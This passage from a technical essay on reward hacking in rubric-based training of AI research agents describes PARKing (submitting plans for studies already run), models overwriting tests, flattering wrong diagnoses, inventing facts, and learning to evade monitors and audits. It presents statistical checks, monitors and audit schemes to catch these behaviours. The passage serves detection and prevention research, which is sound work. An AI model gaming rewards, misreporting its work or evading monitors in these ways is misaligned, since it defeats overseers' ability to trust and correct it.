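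The study should also use data created after registration. Depending on the field, these could be new participants, new test questions, or random seeds that the developer draws once the plan is fixed. New seeds alone aren't enough if the result depends mostly on test questions the agent has already used. If an agent tested 20 nonexistent effects and got one lucky result, it has only a 5% chance of getting that result again with properly new data. A real effect will usually appear again, so new data protect against false findings but not against paying for the same study twice.

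A developer could also require changes to a random sample of plans, such as a different dataset or an extra condition. Yamada thinks that reviewers who demand revisions can reduce PARKing somewhat, since finished data may not fit the revised protocol. If the agent responds by running the revised study, the developer gets new research. Yamada would prefer that the journal send the protocol to an independent laboratory, which is close to an execution audit.

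### When predictions come true too often

An agent that already knows its results will make unusually good predictions. Suppose independent forecasters give each of its 20 hypotheses a 60% chance of being confirmed. If the outcomes are independent and the forecasts are right, the chance that 19 or more come true is

20 × 0.6¹⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.0005,

or about once in 1,900 cases.

This shows that something is wrong with the assumptions, but PARKing is only one possible explanation. The agent may be better than the forecasters. If each prediction really had a 90% chance of coming true, 19 or more of the 20 would come true 39% of the time. The predictions may also depend on each other. If all 20 rest on a single assumption that is 60% likely, they could all come true 60% of the time. A developer who checks 1,000 honest records also has about a 41% chance of finding at least one this extreme.

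A second calculation doesn't need forecasters. Even if every hypothesis is true, 20 independent studies with 80% power have only about a 1% chance of all giving positive results. A perfect record therefore suggests that the studies had much more power than the plans claimed, or that the agent chose among results.

A close match between the claimed and observed effects can be more revealing. Even when the claimed effect is exactly right, the observed effect in a study with 80% power will fall within 5% of it only about one time in nine. Three such matches in a row would happen about once in 700 tries. Repeated close matches suggest that the agent is submitting old data, because even an agent that knew the true effect couldn't predict the chance variation in new data.

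All of these tests need to count every registered plan. Yamada describes a trick called overissuing, in which researchers register many similar studies and report only the successful ones. An agent that registers 33 plans, each with a 60% chance of success, will succeed about 20 times and can create a perfect record by abandoning the rest. PCI Registered Reports discourages this by publishing a notice and the reason whenever authors withdraw an accepted study.

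If an agent's record still looks too good, the developer can ask it to predict the results of studies that someone else designed and the agent had no chance to run. The studies should be unpublished so that the agent can't remember the answers. An agent with real insight should do well on these too. If its success rate drops from 95% to 60%, early access to results becomes a more likely explanation, although the agent may also know its own specialty better.

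### Where agents are likely to do this

*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that people will inevitably register finished studies once preregistration becomes a goal in itself. Whether research agents do this depends much more on how the developer sets up the work. A judge that sees only the text will accept nearly every well-written plan for a finished study, because the text doesn't show that the study has already been run. The reward's vulnerability to this kind of gaming therefore depends almost entirely on how often the agent can run a study before it submits the plan.

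In training like that of Goel and colleagues, the model never runs an experiment, so PARKing can't occur. PARKing is likely when an agent can experiment freely before registering, reruns take little compute, and confirmed predictions earn a second reward. Trying things out and then writing up what worked is a normal way to do computational research, so an agent may start with this habit and need little training to begin PARKing. Of the four human habits, PARKing is the hardest to detect from the plan but probably the easiest to prevent, since the developer controls the compute.

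It is harder to prevent an agent from proposing studies that its model has memorized, because the developer can't withhold what the model has already learned. Such proposals seem likely wherever the reward compares plans with published papers and some of those papers were in the training data. As models memorize more of the literature, searching for the closest published study will become a more important check than searching the agent's own runs.

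## Finding out when plan scores stop tracking plan quality

The checks described so far detect particular habits, but a developer also needs to notice when the plan score as a whole has stopped tracking quality, even if nobody thought to look for the flaw responsible. Goel and colleagues had a held-out judge score the same plans as the training judge, and found that this happened after about step 120. Most of the newer work is on models trained to answer questions in medicine and science, not to write research plans. Those rewards also come from rubrics, so the methods should carry over to plans better than the numerical results.

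### The share of new credit that is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies marked the model's answers against the same rubrics, but these marks never affected the reward.

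A gap between the judge's score and the panel's could come from mistakes that the judge was making before training began. The exploitation rate looks only at what has changed since the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited items.

Suppose a developer tests 300 plans with ten equally weighted items each, or 3,000 items in all. At step 100 the judge marks 1,500 items as met. At step 125 it marks another 100 as met but withdraws credit for 40 others, so the average plan score rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If all three panel members reject 30 of the 100 new credits, the exploitation rate is 30%. Items the panel disagrees on don't count as exploited, so the rate misses some of the judge's mistakes.

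| | Weak judge, first check → last check | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend. With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the judge's score kept climbing. By the panel's score, the model was still better than at the start but had stopped improving. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation.

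The rise from 39% at the first check to 65% is more informative than either figure alone. An inconsistent judge will credit some new items even if the model hasn't changed, and many of those credits will be mistakes. That could explain part of the 39%, but it doesn't easily explain the rise. Each setting had only one training run, though, so some of the differences between settings may be chance.

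The panel also makes mistakes. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical experts, its unanimous rejections scored 80.5, compared with 76.3 for the weak judge and 80.2 for the strong one. Those figures are for ordinary answers by older models. The panel's main advantage may be that the model never trained against it.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of judge error. In a research plan, they might look like this:

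- The judge gives full credit for part of an item (36.0% of cases). The item requires a control group and a rule for excluding data, and the plan has only the control group.
- The judge credits something the text doesn't state (34.6%). The plan calls its sample adequate, and the judge accepts this as a justification of the sample size.
- The judge matches too loosely (29.4%). The item asks for a correction for multiple comparisons, and the plan has a general passage about statistical rigour.

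The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types hardly differed between judges or over training. A developer can therefore reduce the errors before training by splitting compound items. Requiring the judge to quote the text that meets each item, as the judge prompt in *OPD Before RL* (2026) does, should also help.

### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

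Having three large models mark every answer is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the prompt and have the model write several answers. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers with and without the rubric in front of it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

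A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to fit a rubric is less likely when the model can't see the rubric. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them.

In all four runs the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing is better evidence. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in every run. The weak judges' scores kept rising until about the end, so they did not show when to stop.

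The measure treats the rubric as the standard of quality. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap could keep closing while the answers get worse.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

This problem appeared even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the trained and original models, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% without them.

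| Average rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Answers nearly tripled in length during training. A plan rubric that only rewards the inclusion of components would encourage the same behavior.

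The size of the reversal is less certain. The instructions for the comparison without a rubric told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down long answers that contained several, which favors the original model. The reversal was much smaller on a separate set of medical questions, where the panel preferred the original model's answers in 57% of cases with a clear winner. Goel and colleagues' experts preferred the trained model's plans overall, although a word limit kept those plans short.

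A developer can run the same comparison by showing people or held-out judges one plan from the current model and one from the starting model, without the rubric. If they prefer the starting model's plans but the current model's plans score higher on the rubric, the developer needs to change the rubric, because a better judge using the same rubric won't solve the problem.

### Testing the alarms on a planted bias

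In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it is hard to tell whether a warning came in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 whenever it found a particular feature. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total and dated the start of gaming to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

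| What earned the bonus | Start of gaming, instruction-following tasks | Start of gaming, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Didn't occur | Step 68 |
| A particular layout | Step 301 | Didn't occur |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The two runs without gaming probably involved features that the model rarely produced in that kind of answer, which fits the exposure idea. In the other six, gaming began sooner when the feature had been more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. Gaming through self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took over 450 steps to begin. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if this pattern holds for plans, a habit that resembles good work, such as giving confident numbers, will spread sooner than a crude trick.

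The model that learned self-praise got worse on a medical benchmark, scoring 36.1 compared with 42.8 before training. A model trained without the planted bias scored 47.4.

The group also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of gaming. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down when the shortcut became common. The best version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off from the reference by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined steps one at a time each missed gaming in three runs. Every run contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

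A developer could do something similar on a small scale by planting a bias in a short trial run, such as a bonus for naming a prestigious collaborator. If the developer's monitoring doesn't detect the planted bias, it probably won't detect one that arises naturally either.

### Scoring a different part of the rubric each time

When a rubric stays fixed throughout training, a shortcut that satisfies one item keeps earning reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

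A stronger held-out judge scored the model every 20 steps. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's held-out score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Dropout made the later decline smaller.

| Items left out at each step | Held-out score in medicine, steps 400–600 | Held-out score in science, steps 400–600 |
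|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Even when dropout left out half the items, the held-out score in science fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak scores were much closer together than the later scores, so dropout helps a developer who trains for too long more than one who stops near the peak.

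The 1.9-point gain in medicine in the table could be noise. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the items left out, and the two runs differed by more than that gain, scoring 26.2% and 23.1%. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be noise.

Duplicate items weaken the method. If three items cover the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only one time in eight. The group instead drops similar items together, which removes the whole requirement half the time. This version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in their main comparisons, but 1.1 points lower in the other pair of repeated medical runs.

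Nobody has tried this on research plans. The group's training rubrics averaged close to 30 items. A ten-item plan rubric would have only five left, so a plan's score would depend much more on which items remained. A developer would probably want to keep a few essential items, such as staying within the budget, at every step.

### Penalising gaming during training

A developer who knows what kind of gaming to expect can add a monitor, a separate detector that checks each answer for that gaming and triggers a penalty when it finds any. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests monitors on three tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model had learned to game. The model overwrote the tests for its own code, agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses, and filled biographies with invented facts. The paper repeats each experiment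 ten times.

On the coding task, most runs still ended in gaming when the monitor was a language model or a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did better, even when they were no more accurate. Real monitors tend to repeat the same mistakes, which gives the model a pattern to exploit. Four language models that were about equally accurate as monitors before training lost different amounts of accuracy once the model trained against them, and the more capable ones tended to lose less. A monitor's accuracy on old examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once a model trains against it.

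A penalty also has to make gaming pay less than honest work. On the coding task, a response earned 0.5 for code that ran and 3 more for passing the tests, and a flagged response lost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, gaming earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the time, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

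Honest work gets a higher reward here, but it may not with a lighter penalty or a less sensitive monitor. The lightest and least frequent penalties in the experiments failed for this reason, and the model learned to game the reward without needing to hide it. Heavier penalties suppressed gaming more often but gave the model a stronger incentive to learn to satisfy the monitor instead of doing the task. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

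More sensitive thresholds, a stronger monitor and easier training problems helped. With all three, a language-model monitor cut invented facts in biographies by 86 percentage points, while the basic version had made no difference. Even without a monitor, switching from hard to easier problems reduced the share of coding runs that ended in gaming from 100% to 60%. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems in their maths experiments.

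A held-out judge that agrees with the training judge may share its weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found that as a model learned to get past one language-model monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The accuracy of three other monitors, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30 to 34 points on the same responses.

### Carrying out a random sample of plans

Held-out judges read the same text as the training judge. An execution audit compares that text with what happens when someone other than the agent carries out the plan. Si and colleagues' execution study was a one-off version of this.

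Human research has a related kind of audit, which *Addressing researcher fraud* says should establish whether researchers used good practices and followed their protocol. The article expects that academics without audit training would produce something closer to peer review than to a check of documented evidence. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* similarly says that any laboratory can claim to randomise and blind its experiments, but the claim is useful only if others can verify it. An auditor therefore needs a list of specific claims to check rather than a request for an overall opinion.

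The sample should be random, and the developer should draw it after the judge has accepted the plans. Picking the most suspicious plans may find more problems, but it doesn't show how common they are. The auditor then scores two things:

- Completion is how much of the study the auditor could finish within the stated time, budget and sample.
- Accuracy is how closely the plan's checkable claims matched what happened, such as what a dataset contains, how long a run takes, or how fast a hospital recruits patients.

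The score never depends on whether the result was positive, so a study that finds no effect gets full marks if it went as the plan described.

The claimed effect size needs separate treatment because a single study is weak evidence about it. Suppose a plan has 64 people per group and claims an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. To catch 80% of cases where the true effect is only 0.2, the auditor would have to flag every observed effect below about 0.35. That rule would also flag 20% of honest plans whose true effect is 0.5 and, worse, would punish disappointing results. The developer should therefore look only at the average over many plans, and use it to decide whether to stop training, not to penalise single plans.

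| Habit | What it would look like in the audits | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated power | Observed effects average well below the claimed ones | The literature the agent relied on exaggerates effects |
| Safe questions | Nearly every study finishes, and independent forecasters were already sure of the result | The developer asked for replications |
| Unworkable designs | Studies stop early, overspend or replace promised steps | Prices or access changed after the agent wrote the plan |
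| PARKing | The agent's own runs match its claims too closely, and the match disappears when someone else collects new data | The agent's setting differs from the auditor's |

Two of these habits, choosing safe questions and proposing studies the agent has already run, make a plan look good in an audit because the work is easy to finish and describe accurately. Rewarding completion and accuracy would encourage both habits. The developer therefore also needs the independent forecasts and run logs described earlier.

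Small audits detect only large changes. If auditors ran 30 plans from early in training and 30 from late in training, they would usually detect a fall in the completion rate from 80% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, they would need about 290 plans from each stage.

### How many plans to audit

Audits can also deter gaming if failing one costs the agent some reward. The question is how often they have to happen. Suppose that the judge accepts 50% of honest plans and 70% of inflated ones, meaning plans that overstate something an audit can check. An audit catches 80% of inflated plans, and an agent that gets caught loses the reward and pays an equal penalty. If an accepted plan earns 1 and the developer audits a share *a* of accepted plans, the average rewards are

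honest plan: 0.50

inflated plan: 0.70 × (1 − 2 × 0.80 × *a*).

The two are equal when *a* is 0.179, so the developer has to audit about 18% of accepted plans before honesty pays better.

Audits also make mistakes, for instance when a dataset goes offline between the plan and the audit. With false alarms, the required share becomes

*a* = (*i* − *h*) ÷ [(1 + *F*) × (*i* × *c* − *h* × *w*)],

where *h* and *i* are the shares of honest and inflated plans that the judge accepts, *F* is the penalty as a multiple of the reward, *c* is the share of inflated plans that an audit catches, and *w* is the share of honest plans that it wrongly condemns.

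| Change to the example | Share of accepted plans to audit |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Audits wrongly condemn 10% of honest plans | 20% |
| Audits wrongly condemn 20% of honest plans | 22% |
| The judge accepts 90% of inflated plans | 28% |
| Audits catch only 40% of inflated plans | 36% |
| Getting caught costs the reward but nothing more | 36% |

False alarms have little effect on the required share, but they may change what the agent proposes. If they fall mostly on ambitious studies, where more can go wrong, the agent will learn to avoid proposing them. Auditing theory is of limited help here. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for strategic agents but leaves noisy verification and more complex penalties to future work.

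Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, reached a much lower figure by simulating human science as 100 laboratories competing to publish. Without audits, careless laboratories took over in nearly every simulation. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations, and random errors of around 20% in the auditors' counts made no difference. But each audit covered a laboratory's whole record of at least 50 papers and could lead to its closure. The model also assumes that audited laboratories, and those connected to them, work more carefully afterwards. Most of the benefit came from this assumption, which has no obvious equivalent in an agent that learns only from its rewards.

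### Why rare, heavy penalties work badly

A larger penalty may not make up for auditing fewer plans, because a training algorithm responds only to the penalties that turn up in its samples. A person who knows the rules, by contrast, can take into account a penalty they have never received. In theory, if an agent that is caught loses the reward plus a penalty nine times as large, the share of accepted plans that must be audited in the basic example falls from 18% to 3.6%. But the agent would then be caught on only one in 35 accepted inflated plans, instead of one in seven, and training would reinforce the other 34.

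If 5% of the agent's 256 plans per step are inflated, the judge accepts about nine of the inflated ones, and the less frequent audits catch one roughly every four steps. If only 0.1% are inflated, even the more frequent audits catch one about every 39 steps.

The size of the penalty may also have little effect. Many training algorithms compare the plans written for the same goal and divide the differences in reward by their spread. In a group of eight, this limits the push against a penalised plan to √7 (about 2.6) units, whether the penalty is 2 or 200. A huge penalty also makes the other seven plans' rewards look almost identical, so the algorithm learns little about which of them is better.

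Some direct evidence comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, in which Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with random audits built into the reward. An audit replaced the training judge's score with one from stronger judges and subtracted a penalty if the training judge had overrated the answer by too much. The researchers varied how often audits happened but kept the product of audit frequency and penalty constant. Other judges then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

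| Share of answers audited | Size of the fine | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Across the audited runs, the win rate rose by about 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. The algorithm didn't divide by the spread of rewards, so the rare heavy fines weren't scaled down, and a few fined answers dominated each update. Some of the benefit of frequent audits may come from the better judges scoring more answers, although a version with those scores and no fines added only 1.4 points at an audit rate of 5%.

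The group also tried auditing the answers on which two judges disagreed most. Each of these audits was about as effective as a random one. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit. This could mean the model was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits could be chance.

In that experiment, an audit was a score from another model. Carrying out the planned study takes much more compute. If an agent writes 256 honest plans per step and the judge accepts half, auditing 18% of the accepted plans means running about 23 studies. At 384 GPU-hours each, as in the earlier example, that is almost 9,000 GPU-hours per step. A study that takes three months will also finish long after training has changed the model.

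Quick audits, such as opening the datasets, recomputing the statistical power and running the first step, can happen often and affect the reward. Fully executing a few dozen plans, without counting the results toward the reward, can test whether the judge and the quick audits still track plan quality.

### When to stop and what to do next

The maths experiments of Lyu and colleagues suggest how early to start checking. Their model collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before the pattern took off. In the earlier invented example, inflated effect sizes earned 7.7 rewards per step. At that rate, the habit of inflating them would take off after roughly 30 to 100 steps. It could happen sooner, because the rate rises as training reinforces the habit, so a first check at step 100 could come too late.

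The following procedure draws on these results. Its thresholds are suggestions, and nobody has tested them on research plans.

1. Before training, set aside about 300 research goals and choose two or more held-out judges from other model families. Test these judges on pairs of plans that experts have already compared, since the held-out judge that Goel and colleagues used matched the experts' choice only half the time. Write down the stopping rules before seeing any scores.
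2. Every 20 steps, record the training judge's score, the held-out scores, the exploitation rate and the average length of plans. Track each rubric item or guideline separately, because feasibility can get worse while the total still rises. Also record how often every plan for a goal gets full marks. In one run described in *OPD Before RL*, this happened for 41.2% of prompts by step 600, and the rubric could no longer tell those responses apart.
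3. Every 100 steps, compare current plans with the starting model's plans without the rubric. Have a person read the 20 plans on which the judges disagree most, and carry out a few plans chosen at random.
4. Pause if the exploitation rate has risen by 10 percentage points since the first check, or if the held-out scores have been flat for three checks while the training score has kept rising. Read the wrongly credited items before continuing. If plan scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 300 goals has a standard error of about 0.012, so a single small dip means little.
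5. Stop if the held-out scores fall at three checks in a row, if people prefer the starting model's plans, or if audited studies fail clearly more often than before. Go back to the saved version with the best held-out score, and confirm its quality on new goals, because the best of 20 versions will have been partly lucky.
6. Find the cause. If held-out judges using the same rubric reject the new credits, the developer needs a better judge or clearer items. If they accept the credits but prefer the older plans without the rubric, the rubric needs repair, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes a way to find and fix such defects before training. If every judge approves of plans that then fail in execution, the text doesn't contain enough information, and the reward needs checks on real data and resources.
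7. Measure exposure again before restarting. If a held-out judge has become part of the reward, choose a new one to replace it.
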